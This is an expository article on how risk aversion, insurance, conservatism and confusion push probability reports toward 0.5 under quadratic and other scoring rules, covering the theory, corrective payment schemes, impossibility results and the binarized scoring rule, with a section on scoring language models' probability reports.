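# Risk aversion, hedging and conservatism in the probability reports of people and language models under scoring rules

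## What a scoring rule pays for, and why a report can differ from a belief

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a reported probability and the outcome into a number. Meteorologists use scoring rules to grade forecasters. Economists use them to pay participants in experiments for stating how likely they think something is, and AI researchers use them to test and train language models, the programs that generate the text in chatbots.

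Under the scoring rules in common use, anyone who wants the highest average payment does best by reporting the probability they believe. But people often care about more than the average. Someone who dislikes uncertain income can gain by reporting a probability closer to 0.5 than the one they hold, because the payment then depends less on the outcome. Whether language models do anything similar is a newer question and a harder one to pose, because it is not obvious what would count as paying a language model.

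Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, described weather forecasters who chose their forecasts to suit the scoring system, which he called "hedging" or "playing the system". They did this because it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect the score than to predict the weather. He proposed penalising the squared distance between the forecast probabilities and what happened, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2 (as bad as possible). In his example, it rained on three of ten occasions. A forecaster who cannot tell which occasions are more likely to be rainy does best to give a 0.3 probability of rain every time, for a penalty of 0.42. Forecasting "no rain" with certainty every time would give a penalty of 0.60.

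### The quadratic rule and a belief of 0.75

Write r for the reported probability of an event, and x for the outcome: 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The quadratic scoring rule pays

S = 1 − (r − x)²

which comes to 1 − (1 − r)² if the event happens and 1 − r² if it does not. The Brier score is the same rule written as a loss, so that lower is better.

A scoring rule assigns a payment or score to a probability report. The rule is proper if reporting one's belief gives an expected payment or score at least as high as any other report would. This expected value is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by the probability the reporter gives each one. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule "strictly proper" if every other report has a lower expected value. A flat fee is proper but not strictly proper, and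 it gives nobody a reason to be honest because it pays the same for every report.

The quadratic rule is strictly proper, and the proof is short; Healy, in *ExpEcon Methods*, a set of course slides, writes it out in dollars. With belief p, the expected payment from reporting r is

p[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)[1 − r²].

The slope of this expression in r is 2p(1 − r) − 2(1 − p)r, which is zero only at r = p. Rearranging the terms also shows that reporting r instead of p lowers the expected score by exactly (r − p)², so small departures from honesty lose very little. With a dollar at stake, someone who shifts a report by 0.05 from their belief loses a quarter of a cent on average.

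Without the squares, the rule would reward exaggerated reports. If it paid r dollars when the event happens and 1 − r when it does not, a person with a belief of 0.75 would expect 62.5 cents from reporting 0.75 and 75 cents from reporting 1. The other common proper rule, the logarithmic, pays the logarithm of the probability reported for whatever happened. *A Penny for Your Thoughts* (Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele, 2014) explains that this score falls without limit as the probability nears zero, so experimenters who pay in money have to set a lower limit on it.

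Suppose someone believes an event has a 0.75 chance and faces the quadratic rule with a dollar at stake. Here is what the rule would pay them for each of four possible reports.

| Report | Payment if the event happens | Payment if it does not | Average at belief 0.75 | Gap between payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | $0.7500 | $0.7500 | $0.7500 | $0.00 |
| 0.60 | $0.8400 | $0.6400 | $0.7900 | $0.20 |
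| 0.75 | $0.9375 | $0.4375 | $0.8125 | $0.50 |
| 0.90 | $0.9900 | $0.1900 | $0.7900 | $0.80 |

The honest report, 0.75, has the highest average payment, but the payment varies by 50 cents depending on the outcome. A report of 0.50 removes this swing. Reports of 0.60 and 0.90 are equally far from the belief and lower the average payment by the same amount, but 0.60 shrinks the swing to 20 cents and 0.90 widens it to 80. A person who cares only about the average has no reason to prefer either of these two reports, but a person who dislikes the swing will prefer 0.60.

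Risk aversion is preferring a certain amount to a gamble with the same average. A risk-averse person would take a certain $0.8125 over the gamble that comes with an honest report, but the only certain amount the rule offers is $0.75, for a report of 0.5. The person's choice therefore depends on how much they would give up to avoid the risk. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, use the same example with a stake of 100, where the choice is between a certain 75 and a gamble on 93.75 or 43.75 that averages 81.25. Anyone who would give up more than 6.25 to avoid that gamble does better by reporting 0.5 than by reporting the truth. A report between the two may do better still, and the best one depends on the person's utility function, which describes how much they value different amounts of money. Holt (2026), in *Belief elicitation and learning*,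 treats this as the central problem with the quadratic rule, since reporting equal probabilities removes both the risk and the information about what the person believes. One attempt to solve it is to pay people in chances of winning a fixed prize instead of in money.

### Four ways to end up too near 0.5

Risk aversion is only one possible explanation for a moderate report, and the terms for describing such reports are used inconsistently. Brier used "hedging" for any gaming of the score, while some economists use it for something narrower that involves two separate payments. Here, "shading toward 0.5" means reporting a probability nearer to 0.5 than the one believed, whatever the cause. "Hedging" means shading done to narrow the gap between the payments in the two outcomes, as in the table.

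Insurance across tasks means choosing a report whose payment would offset a possible loss in another paid task. Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2008), in *Belief Elicitation in Experiments*, call this hedging and illustrate it with a two-player game. If the first player plays safe, both players get 10. If she takes a chance on her partner, she gets 14 if the partner cooperates and 7 if not. Before making that choice, each participant guesses how many of the nine others in the room would cooperate as the partner, and earns up to 15 for accuracy.

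Suppose a participant takes the chance and expects seven of the nine to cooperate. Guessing seven pays her 15 if she is right but only 8.3 if just one cooperates, which is also when the game will most likely leave her with 7. If she guesses four instead, she gives up 1.7 in the good case and gains 5 in the bad one, so the pessimistic guess acts as insurance against a bad outcome in the game.

Insurance moves a report toward whichever outcome would hurt the person reporting, which need not be toward 0.5. Someone who has bet on an event they already think unlikely may report an even lower probability. The other stake need not be money. Blanco and colleagues mention a surgeon who estimates the chances of an operation on which the surgeon's reputation depends. For laboratory experiments, they propose paying for either the game or the guess, picked at random, so that participants cannot use one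 to insure against a loss on the other.

Conservatism is different because the report can be honest. It means changing a belief too little in response to evidence, which leaves the belief itself too moderate. For example, one cage holds two red balls for every white ball, and another holds two white balls for every red. An experimenter picks a cage by a coin toss and draws three reds and a white from it, putting each ball back before the next draw. Each red doubles the odds that the draws come from the mostly red cage, and each white halves them, so the odds are now 4 to 1 and the probability is 0.8. If a person who has followed all this feels only 0.65 sure and reports 0.65, the report is already honest, and changing the payment formula cannot make it more so.

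The remaining reasons a report can differ from a belief are misunderstanding and noise. Schlag and colleagues observe that a payment scheme reveals a belief only if participants understand what the scheme implies for them and know how to express their sense of likelihood as a number. Someone confused by a quadratic formula may report 0.5 because it seems the natural way to express "no idea". Even random error tends to moderate reports of strong beliefs, because the scale is bounded. If the belief is 0.95, the report can be at most 0.05 too high but up to 0.95 too low.

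### Why experimenters fix the probability themselves

Suppose the evidence supports 0.75 and four people report 0.6. The first believes 0.75 but reports less to narrow the gap between what she is paid if the event happens and what she is paid if it doesn't. The second also believes 0.75 but has a bet on the event and is using the lower report to hedge it. The third believes 0.6 because he took in too little of the evidence, and the fourth misread the payment table. The experimenter can't observe their beliefs, so she can't tell these cases apart from the reports.

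Healy makes a related point with a choice between $100 if an event happens, $100 if it does not, and $75 for certain. A person who cares only about the average payoff takes the $75 whenever their belief that the event will happen is between 0.25 and 0.75. A risk-averse person takes it over a wider range of beliefs. So an experimenter who sees someone choose the $75 cannot infer the range their belief falls in without knowing their attitude to risk.

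The usual solution is to use an induced probability, which the experimenter fixes and makes known or computable, so that anyone can recognise an honest report. Suppose a participant is shown a bag with 75 black chips and 25 white ones and is asked for the chance that a random chip is black. If the participant answers 0.6, slow learning from evidence is no longer a plausible explanation, because there was nothing to learn. If no other payment depends on the draw, insurance is ruled out too. Hedging and confusion both remain possible, and separating them requires a further step, such as changing the stakes or testing whether the participant understood the rules.

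A participant who is told the odds outright can simply repeat them, so many experimenters supply only enough information to work the probability out, as with the two cages. But this brings conservatism back, and the experimenter cannot tell whether a participant's faulty arithmetic is adding to the distortion from the payment rule or cancelling part of it. Schlag and colleagues consider directly stated odds the least problematic benchmark, though they allow that people may treat a known chance differently from a hunch about another person's behaviour.

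Real-world frequencies are a poorer test of honesty, because overconfidence and hedging can cancel out. Suppose a forecaster believes that certain events have a probability of 0.9, when they actually happen three times in four, and hedges by reporting 0.75. The reports will match the frequency of the events, so comparing them with outcomes alone would reveal neither the overconfidence nor the hedging.

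### What it means to pay a language model

An experimenter can hand a person ten dollars. For a language model, researchers have used two quite different substitutes.

A stated payment is a scoring rule or reward that the researcher describes in the prompt, the text the model responds to. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) use one in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In the prompt, they show a model a table of past cases, each with an outcome and in most versions some yes-or-no features, and ask for the probability that a new case will be positive. They give the quadratic rule for both outcomes and add that reporting one's true subjective probability gives the highest expected score. The score has no consequences for the model, which gets no money and whose weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds, don't change. A model that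 answers honestly after reading the sentence about the highest expected score may also only be following advice.

A training reward is a score that researchers use to update a model's weights. Sun and colleagues also do this, in a separate part of their work. Their reward is 1 minus the squared gap between the model's report and the true probability, which they know from how they constructed the problem. In most forecasting nobody knows the true probability, but a proper rule can still be used because it needs only the report and the outcome. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) uses five different proper rules as rewards, with yes-or-no questions about news events that have since been settled. The training procedure compares several answers to the same question and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

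A training reward changes a model whether or not the model has any attitude toward the reward. Training that aims to maximize the average score gives a point gained in one outcome the same weight as a point lost in another, so it contains no risk aversion unless someone adds it. Such training can still leave a model with reports that are too moderate. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains language models to forecast events, distinguishes an information gap from a reporting gap. A model that answers 0.6 has an information gap if it never found the decisive article, and a reporting gap if it did. Even a reporting gap doesn't prove that the model is hedging, since it may have drawn the wrong conclusion from what it read.

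Stated payments raise a deeper difficulty. Experiments on people make the mild assumption that participants would rather have more money than less. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that the corresponding assumption for a language model, that it has a specific utility function, is strong and hard to justify, and that it is difficult to offer a model a reward credibly. Even the ordinary definition of belief assumes that the person wants something. Healy defines having a belief of 0.75 in an event as being indifferent between a prize if the event happens and the same prize with probability 0.75. Someone who did not want the prize would be indifferent between any two such offers, so the definition could not determine their belief.

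So anyone who explains a model's moderate report as hedging assumes that the model has something that works like a belief and differs from the number it gives. They also assume that the stated payment influences that number by leading the model to trade a higher average payment for more certainty. All of this could be true of some model. But a model could also answer 0.6 because the human writing it learned from is full of cautious estimates, or it could treat the scoring rule as a textbook exercise and solve it correctly without preferring any payment to any other.

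Yamin and colleagues allow that a reported probability might be text unconnected to anything else the model does. Without assuming what the model prefers, they ask for a probability in one conversation and a decision about the same case in another, then check whether the decisions help predict the outcome after accounting for the reported probability. If they do, the decisions reflect something the report leaves out. Sun and colleagues instead measure how far the report is from a probability they set themselves, without assuming that the report is the model's true belief. They list possible reasons for a gap, including a different starting assumption, evidence the model failed to extract, faulty updating, and a question that mismeasures the belief, and only the last of these leaves room for hedging.

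## How risk aversion changes the best report: the theory

Economists usually describe attitudes to risk with expected utility. Each amount of money x has a utility u(x), and a person picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities. If u is a straight line, the person cares only about the average amount of money. If u is concave, each extra cent adds less utility than the one before, and the person is risk averse. If u is convex, each extra cent adds more, and the person is risk seeking.

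In *Nonlinear Utility and the Probability Score* (1970), Winkler and Murphy showed that risk aversion moves a forecaster's best report away from 0 and 1, and that risk seeking moves it toward them.

### The condition for the best report

Call the quadratic rule's two payments S₁ = 1 − (1 − r)² if the event happens and S₀ = 1 − r² if it does not. With belief p, the expected utility of reporting r is

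p·u(S₁) + (1 − p)·u(S₀).

Raising r a little raises S₁ at the rate 2(1 − r) and lowers S₀ at the rate 2r. At the best report the gain and the loss balance:

p·u′(S₁)·2(1 − r) = (1 − p)·u′(S₀)·2r.

Here u′ is marginal utility, the value of a little more money to someone who already has that amount. Rearranging gives

r/(1 − r) = [p/(1 − p)] × [u′(S₁)/u′(S₀)].

So the reported odds equal the believed odds times a ratio of marginal utilities. For someone who cares only about their average monetary payoff, the ratio is 1, so the best report is the honest one.

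Suppose a risk-averse person's belief p lies between 0.5 and 1. (Beliefs below 0.5 are the mirror image.) Any report above 0.5 makes S₁ larger than S₀, so an extra cent is worth less if the event happens than if it doesn't. The ratio is then below 1, so the reported odds are lower than the believed odds, but they stay above even odds. At r = 0.5 both payments are $0.75 and the ratio is exactly 1, so a slightly higher report raises expected utility. At r = p a slightly higher report lowers it. Expected utility has a single peak in r when u is concave, so the best report lies strictly between 0.5 and p.

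With square-root utility, for example, marginal utility is proportional to 1/√x, so the ratio is √(S₀/S₁). A belief of 0.75 then gives a best report of about 0.69, and a belief of 0.72 gives about 0.67. The person gains very little by shading. With a dollar at stake, the honest report of 0.75 is worth as much to them as a certain 79.5 cents, and a report of 0.69 is worth 79.9 cents.

With convex utility the ratio exceeds 1 and the best report is more extreme than the belief. If u(x) = x², a belief of 0.6 gives a best report of 0.8, and anyone whose belief is above two thirds does best to report 1. If the taste for risk is strong enough, there can be two best reports. Kothiyal, Spinu and Wakker (2011), in *Comonotonic Proper Scoring Rules to Measure Ambiguity and Subjective Beliefs*, give an example with u(x) = e^(2.5x) and an event of probability 0.5. The best reports are 0.14 and 0.86, and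 the honest report of 0.5 is worse than any report near it.

Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion*, derive the same condition for any smooth, strictly proper rule that treats the two outcomes alike, not just the quadratic one. They also prove that a more risk-averse person shades their reports further toward 0.5, and show that this shift has no simple counterpart with three or more outcomes. Suppose someone believes three outcomes have probabilities of 0.30, 0.05 and 0.65. Under the logarithmic rule, with one particular concave utility function, the best reports are about 0.35, 0.14 and 0.51. The report for the first outcome has moved past one third. Risk aversion brings the ratios between the probabilities closer to 1, but individual reports can end up on either side of an even split.

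The best report therefore depends on how the experimenter divides up the possibilities. A risk-averse person who thinks three outcomes are equally likely will report one third for each if asked about all three. If asked only whether the first will happen, the same person does best to report a probability above one third.

### Reports of exactly 0.5

Liu and Saona introduce the problem as a choice between an honest report, which is a gamble, and a report of 0.5, which brings a certain payment. This leaves out all the reports in between. Consider someone with the exponential utility function u(x) = −e^(−3x), with x in dollars, and a belief of 0.75. The honest report is worth 72.9 cents to this person, so they prefer the certain 75 cents from reporting 0.5. But their best report is 0.61, which is worth 77.8 cents to them.

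A smooth utility function can bring the best report as close to 0.5 as you like, but never exactly to 0.5 unless the belief is 0.5. Moving the report from 0.5 to 0.51 adds about a cent if the event happens and takes away about a cent if it doesn't. At a belief of 0.75 that is a favourable bet, and the risk hardly matters because even a very cautious person's utility function is nearly straight over such a small range.

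A utility function with a kink at $0.75 can make 0.5 the best report for a range of beliefs. Loss aversion, which means feeling a loss more strongly than an equal gain, can produce that kink. Suppose a person regards the certain $0.75 from reporting 0.5 as already theirs, and a cent below it counts λ times as much as a cent above it. A small move from 0.5 toward 1 is then worthwhile only if p is greater than λ(1 − p). With λ = 2, anyone whose belief is between one third and two thirds reports exactly 0.5. Above two thirds, the reported odds are half the believed odds, so a belief of 0.75 gives a report of 0.6. These results depend on the starting point, because a person who measures from zero sees every payment as a gain, and loss aversion then makes no difference.

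Kothiyal and colleagues get a similar flat stretch from probability weighting, the tendency to treat outcomes as if they were more or less likely than one believes. In their model, the weight an event receives depends on whether it brings the better or the worse payment, and a pessimist overweights whichever outcome is worse. The event brings the better payment when the report is above 0.5 and the worse one when it is below. A pessimist whose belief is near 0.5 therefore reports 0.5, because a report on either side would make one outcome worse than the other, and they would overweight that outcome.

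Kothiyal and colleagues illustrate this with square-root utility and a weighting curve that gives an even chance of the better payment a weight of about 0.45. The best report is then 0.5 for every belief from about 0.43 to 0.57. Outside that range, the weighting adds to the effect of utility. For example, the best report for a belief of 0.75 is about 0.61, compared with 0.69 with utility alone.

If a report of 0.61 comes from smooth risk aversion, an experimenter who knows the person's utility function can recover the belief behind it. But a loss-averse or pessimistic person who reports exactly 0.5 could have held any belief in the range where 0.5 is the best report.

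### Larger and smaller stakes

Multiplying every payment by ten does not change the best report for someone who cares only about the average payment. For a risk-averse person, whether it does depends on the shape of the utility function u. The table below gives the best reports at a belief of 0.75 for u(x) = −e^(−x) and u(x) = √x, with x in dollars. In the last column, the person also counts a fixed $10 fee as part of the payment.

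| Most the rule can pay | Exponential utility | Square-root utility | Square-root utility, counting a $10 fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.678 | 0.694 | 0.746 |
| $2 | 0.636 | 0.694 | 0.742 |
| $5 | 0.578 | 0.694 | 0.733 |
| $10 | 0.546 | 0.694 | 0.724 |

Under square-root utility, higher stakes change both marginal utilities by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller generalize this using relative risk aversion, which measures how cautious a person is about gambling a given share of the money. Larger stakes lead to more shading if relative risk aversion rises with the amount of money, and to less if it falls. Adding a fixed fee, by contrast, leaves the exponential column unchanged but brings the square-root reporter much closer to reporting honestly.

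The last column raises the question of whether people count their savings along with the payment. If they did, hardly anyone would shade a report with only a dollar at stake. Kothiyal and colleagues note that linear utility is plausible for the moderate sums most experiments pay. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller instead cite gambling experiments in which Holt and Laury found substantial risk aversion over small amounts. The theory of shading requires something like the second view, in which people judge the experiment's payments more or less separately from their savings.

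One remedy, which Healy traces to the statistician Leonard Savage, is to make the payments small. This would work for the person in the exponential column but have no effect on the one in the square-root column. It would also reduce the already slight cost of a careless answer.

### Repairs that require knowing the reporter

An experimenter who knows a person's utility function can choose payments that cancel its effect on the report. In the method Winkler described in 1969, the experimenter pays u⁻¹(S) instead of S, where S is the score from a proper rule and u⁻¹ is the inverse of the utility function. For someone with square-root utility, this means paying the square of the quadratic score. The person's utility from the payment is then the original quadratic score, so an honest report is best again. A report of 0.75 now pays 87.9 cents or 19.1 cents, and a report of 0.5 pays a certain 56.25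 cents. The honest report of 0.75 is riskier than it was under the original payments, but the safe report of 0.5 is now much less attractive.

The same idea explains an odd result that Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller mention. The rule without squares pays r or 1 − r dollars, so people who care only about their average payment have a reason to exaggerate. But the rule is proper for someone with logarithmic utility, because the logarithm of those payments is the logarithmic scoring rule.

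Assuming the wrong utility function can push reports in the other direction. Someone who cares only about the average payment responds to the squared payments like the risk seeker with u(x) = x², reporting 0.8 for a belief of 0.6 and 1 for a belief of 0.75. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller warn that such errors are hard to avoid because experimenters generally estimate utility within an assumed family of functions, measurements of risk aversion are noisy, and a person's mood can shift them.

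Offerman and co-authors took a different approach in *A truth serum for non-Bayesians* (2009). They left the payments alone and corrected the reports afterward. Kothiyal and colleagues set out the procedure in three steps:

1. Ask the person to report on events with known probabilities, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and pay by the quadratic rule. The answers trace a correction curve.
2. Ask for a report on the event of interest, under the same rule.
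3. Find the known probability that drew the same report, and take that as the belief.

Suppose a person reports 0.69 for an event with a known probability of 0.75. If they later report 0.69 for the chance that a stranger will cooperate, the experimenter takes their actual belief to be 0.75. The experimenter does not need to estimate utility or probability weighting, because both affected the two reports in the same way. However, every participant must answer a long series of preliminary questions.

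The method is imprecise where the curve is flat or shallow. If a person answers 0.5 for all known probabilities from 0.43 to 0.57, a later answer of 0.5 could mean any of them. Where the curve is shallow, a small random error in the report becomes a larger error in the inferred belief. The method also requires an assumption about events the person thinks unlikely. Such an event never brings the better payment, so the experimenter can't observe the weight the person would give it if it did, and has to assume that the curve is symmetric around 0.5.

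Kothiyal and colleagues solve both problems by adding a constant to the payment made when the event happens, for example a dollar when the quadratic rule pays up to a dollar. Whatever the report, that payment is then at least as large as the one made when the event doesn't happen, so the order of the two payments never flips and the flat stretch disappears. The constant does not make the reports more honest. Someone with square-root utility and no probability weighting would now report about 0.41 for an even chance. But each report corresponds to one belief, so researchers can invert the curve to recover the belief.

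Even then, the correction assumes that people treat a probability they have estimated as they would a known one, but many people dislike betting when they don't know the odds. Kothiyal and colleagues acknowledge that decision theorists disagree about whether that dislike is part of a person's beliefs or part of their attitude toward the bet.

Liu and Saona return to changing the payments, for people with exponential utility u(z) = −e^(−θz), where θ measures risk aversion and the experimenter knows it. They characterise every rule that makes honesty optimal for such a person. Replace each payment s with A = e^(−θs), which is smaller when the payment is larger. Maximising expected utility is the same as minimising the average of A. Under any fixed report, that average changes along a straight line as the belief changes. Honesty is optimal exactly when each report's line touches a positive concave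 curve G at the matching belief and lies on or above it elsewhere. In symbols,

s(r, x) = −(1/θ)·log[G(r) + g(r)(x − r)],

where g(r) is the slope of G at r, or any slope between the left and right slopes if G has a corner there.

A simple choice is to let A rise linearly with the squared error, from e^(−θ) for a perfect report to 1 for the worst possible one. With θ = 1 and a maximum payment of $1, a report of 0.75 then pays 89.8 cents if the event happens and 32.4 cents if it doesn't, while a report of 0.5 pays 64.3 cents either way. If this person's belief is 0.75, the honest report is worth as much to them as a certain 72.1 cents, so they no longer gain by reporting 0.5. As θ approaches zero, these payments approach those of the ordinary quadratic rule.

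Liu and Saona also ask which of these rules gives a forecaster the most reason to do costly research before reporting. If payments must stay within fixed limits, one of the best rules pays the same for all reports on the same side of the prior (the probability before any research). With a prior of 0.5, the forecaster earns as much for reporting 0.6 as for reporting 0.9. An honest report is still optimal, but it ties with other reports, so a rule that motivates research well can be poor at revealing the forecaster's exact belief.

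### What fixed money payments can reveal about a stranger

Often the experimenter knows neither the belief nor the utility function. Schlag and van der Weele (2013), in *Eliciting Probabilities, Means, Medians, Variances and Covariances without Assuming Risk Neutrality*, prove that in that case no rule with fixed money payments can recover the probability. A payment is fixed if the report and the outcome together determine it, with no further lottery. They explain that the experimenter has two unknowns but only one observation, the outcome.

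An honest report is optimal only if the rates at which the two payments change with the report balance both the believed odds and the ratio of marginal utilities. When the two payments differ, two people with the same belief but different utility functions need different rates. A rule has only one pair of rates at each report, so it can't make honesty optimal for both. Making the two payments equal at every report doesn't help, because everyone would then choose whichever report paid most, whatever they believed.

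Some rules keep honesty optimal for everyone, if we allow other reports to do equally well. Liu and Saona find all the rules that are proper for every positive θ. Leaving aside reports of exactly 0 or 1, there are only two kinds. In the first, the payment doesn't depend on the report. The second pays a fixed higher amount if the outcome reported as more likely happens and a fixed lower amount if it doesn't, like a bet on that outcome.

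Their proof begins with people so risk averse that only the lower of the two payments matters to them. Every report other than 0 or 1 must have the same lower payment, because otherwise these people would all choose the report whose lower payment was highest, whatever they believed. If two reports give that lower payment in the same outcome, they must also give the same payment in the other outcome, or everyone would prefer the report that pays more. So there are at most two different pairs of payments, one that pays more if the event happens and one that pays more if it doesn't. People with different values of θ switch between these pairs at the same belief only if the two higher payments are equal, in which case they switch at 0.5.

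When someone reports 0 or 1 and turns out to be wrong, the rule can also pay less than the usual lower amount. This extra penalty discourages anyone with the slightest doubt from claiming certainty, but it doesn't help distinguish a belief of 0.6 from one of 0.9.

The result is strong because it holds even if the experimenter knows that everyone has exponential utility and is unsure only of θ. Even then, the experimenter can learn only which outcome a person thinks more likely. According to Liu and Saona, Lambert reached much the same limit in 2011 from weaker assumptions. Lambert's result covers broad classes of people who hold definite probabilities but need not maximise expected utility. It shows that payments that depend only on the report and the outcome can generally reveal only whether an event is more likely than not. Lambert also found that the experimenter can recover exact probabilities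 by randomising over fixed money prizes instead.

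## Paying in chances of a prize: the theory of the binarized scoring rule

When the quadratic rule pays in money, a reporter can end up with many different amounts, and the experimenter doesn't know how much the reporter values each one. Under the binarized scoring rule, also called lottery payment, the reporter either wins a fixed prize, say $10, or gets nothing. A better score raises the chance of winning but doesn't change the size of the prize.

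According to Schlag and van der Weele, Smith wrote in 1961 that he had adapted the idea of paying in chances of a prize from a 1954 book by Savage, but Savage credited Smith in 1971. Roth and Malouf were the first to use it in an experiment, in 1979, to make people bargain as if they cared only about averages. Allen (1987), in *Discovering Personal Probabilities When Utility Functions are Unknown*, used lottery tickets to build scoring rules for an expert whose utility function nobody knows. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, name McKelvey and Page's 1990 experiment as the earliest they know of that paid for beliefs this way. Schlag and van der Weele then showed how to convert any score that has a lowest and a highest value into chances of a prize. Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, independently worked out much the same method,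 gave it its current name, and published it as *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (2013).

### From report to prize

For a yes-or-no event, the procedure has five steps:

1. The participant reports a probability r.
2. The event happens or it doesn't.
3. The experimenter works out the loss, which is (1 − r)² if the event happened and r² if it didn't.
4. A computer draws a number K between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely whatever the report and the outcome.
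5. The participant wins the prize if the loss is smaller than K, and otherwise gets nothing.

The chance that K exceeds a given loss is 1 minus the loss, which is the quadratic score. For example, if a participant reports 0.75 and the event happens, the loss is 0.0625, so the participant has a 0.9375 chance of winning the prize. The money version with a dollar at stake would pay 93.75 cents. If the participant believes the event has a 0.75 chance, an honest report gives an overall chance of winning of 0.8125, while a report of 0.5 lowers it to 0.75. Erkal and colleagues note that if the prize equals the most the money version can pay, the two rules have the same average payment for every report.

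Under the money version, a cautious person can guarantee 75 cents by reporting 0.5. Under the lottery version, that report leaves a 25% chance of getting nothing, compared with 18.75% for an honest report, so moving toward 0.5 is no longer safer.

### Why the utility function drops out

Let Q(r) be the overall chance of winning after a report of r. The expected utility of that report is

Q(r)·u($10) + [1 − Q(r)]·u($0) = u($0) + [u($10) − u($0)]·Q(r).

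The term in brackets is positive for anyone who prefers $10 to nothing, and it doesn't depend on the report. So the report that maximizes Q(r) also maximizes expected utility. The curvature of the utility function between $0 and $10 doesn't matter, because no payment falls there. Q(r) is the expected quadratic score, so it is largest when r equals the belief.

When the quadratic rule pays up to $10, the best report for the person with exponential utility falls from 0.75 to 0.546. If the same score instead sets the chance of winning a $10 prize, their best report is 0.75. The experimenter doesn't need to estimate the person's utility function or ask a long series of preliminary questions.

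Paying in chances of a prize can also recover the probability held by someone whose utility function is unknown, which has been proved impossible for any rule with fixed money payments. Only two amounts are possible, so every utility function that ranks the prize above nothing leads to the same choice.

To convert another score, Schlag and van der Weele set the chance of winning to

(score − lowest possible score) / (highest possible score − lowest possible score).

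The logarithmic score fits this formula only if the experimenter sets a minimum score, and Schlag and colleagues point out that the rule is then no longer strictly proper.

Paying in chances of a prize doesn't make an improper rule proper. The rule without squares, for example, still rewards exaggerated reports. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012), in *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries*, note that an experimenter can recover beliefs from this rule when it pays in money and she knows how risk averse people are. She can't recover them this way when it pays in chances, because people then act as if they were risk neutral.

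Hossain and Okui extend the method to other questions by changing the loss. For a quantity such as a company's earnings, the best report is the mean of one's beliefs under a squared loss and the median under an absolute loss. The proof requires every possible loss to be smaller than the largest possible draw. Once the loss reaches that draw, the chance of winning is zero, and a larger error can't reduce it further.

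### How little a wrong report costs

Reporting r instead of the belief p lowers the expected quadratic score by (r − p)², and here that score is the chance of winning. Someone who believes 0.75 and reports 0.65 wins with a chance of 0.8025 instead of 0.8125. With a $10 prize, this difference of one percentage point is worth ten cents on average. A report of 0.70 lowers the chance of winning by a quarter of a percentage point, and even a report of 0.5 lowers it by only 6.25 percentage points.

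The proof shows that honesty is best, but not that it is much better than the alternatives. A person who finds 0.65 more comfortable to say, or who hasn't thought hard about the evidence, may not change their answer for one more percentage point of chance at the prize. The quadratic rule paid in money penalizes small misreports just as lightly for someone who cares only about their average payment, so small habits or misunderstandings could outweigh the incentives under either rule.

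The chance of winning has to stay between 0 and 1, and Healy shows that this limits how strongly a proper rule can penalize misreports. Let G(p) be the chance of winning for an honest reporter with belief p. For any proper rule, the slope of G at p is the chance of winning if the event happens minus the chance if it doesn't. That difference must be between −1 and 1, so the slope can rise by at most 2 as the belief goes from 0 to 1. The faster the slope rises near a belief, the more a small misreport there lowers the chance of winning. The quadratic rule spreads the whole rise evenly, so any other rule that penalizes misreports more near some beliefs must penalize them less near others. A larger prize does make each percentage point of the chance worth more. With a $100 prize, each point is worth $1 on average.

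The two chances of winning may also mislead a participant who doesn't weigh them by how likely the event is. Take Healy's figures for a belief of 0.05. An honest report wins with a chance of 99.75% if the event doesn't happen and 9.75% if it does. A report of 0.25 changes these chances to 93.75% and 43.75%. This lowers the overall chance of winning by 4 percentage points, because the gain of 34 points comes only one time in twenty, while the loss of 6 points comes the rest of the time. A participant who compares only the sizes of the gain and the loss may think the report of 0.25 is better.

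Under every proper rule with smooth payments, a small move from an honest report of 0.05 toward 0.5 must add about nineteen times as much in the unlikely outcome as it takes away in the likely one, because the odds against the unlikely outcome are nineteen to one. Switching to another such rule can't remove this imbalance. Experiments would have to show whether it tempts people to move their reports toward 0.5.

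### What the proof assumes about the reporter

The proof assumes that the reporter prefers a higher chance of the prize to a lower one, which is hard to dispute when the prize is money. It also assumes that the reporter combines the two stages of the lottery. In the first stage, the event happens or doesn't, with subjective probabilities. In the second, the computer draws a number with known odds. In an example from Harrison and colleagues, a person reports a 0.30 chance of drawing a red ball, and the prize is $50. This report gives a 51% chance of winning if the ball is red and a 91% chance if it is white. A person who believes red has a 0.3 chance should treat this as a single lottery with a 79% chance of $50.

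Economists call this the reduction of compound lotteries. Without it, people may again shade their reports. Suppose someone values a chance c of winning at √c in each outcome, and then averages the two values using their beliefs. To this person, an honest report is a gamble over chances. The arithmetic is the same as for square-root utility in money, so a belief of 0.75 again gives a best report of about 0.69. Healy proves that if honesty is best for someone under every rescaled version of the binarized quadratic rule, that person must reduce compound lotteries.

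Expected utility, on the other hand, is more than the proof needs. If a person combines the stages and then distorts the overall chance, they still want that chance to be as high as possible. Harrison and colleagues show this for rank-dependent utility, a theory in which people weight outcomes according to how good they are. The value of a report becomes

w(Q(r))·u($50) + [1 − w(Q(r))]·u($0),

where w is a weighting function that rises with the chance. The report that maximises Q(r) also maximises this expression. The pessimist who reports exactly 0.5 for a range of beliefs under the money rule therefore has no reason to do so here. Hossain and Okui extend the result to any theory in which people prefer a higher chance of the better prize, provided their beliefs are definite probabilities.

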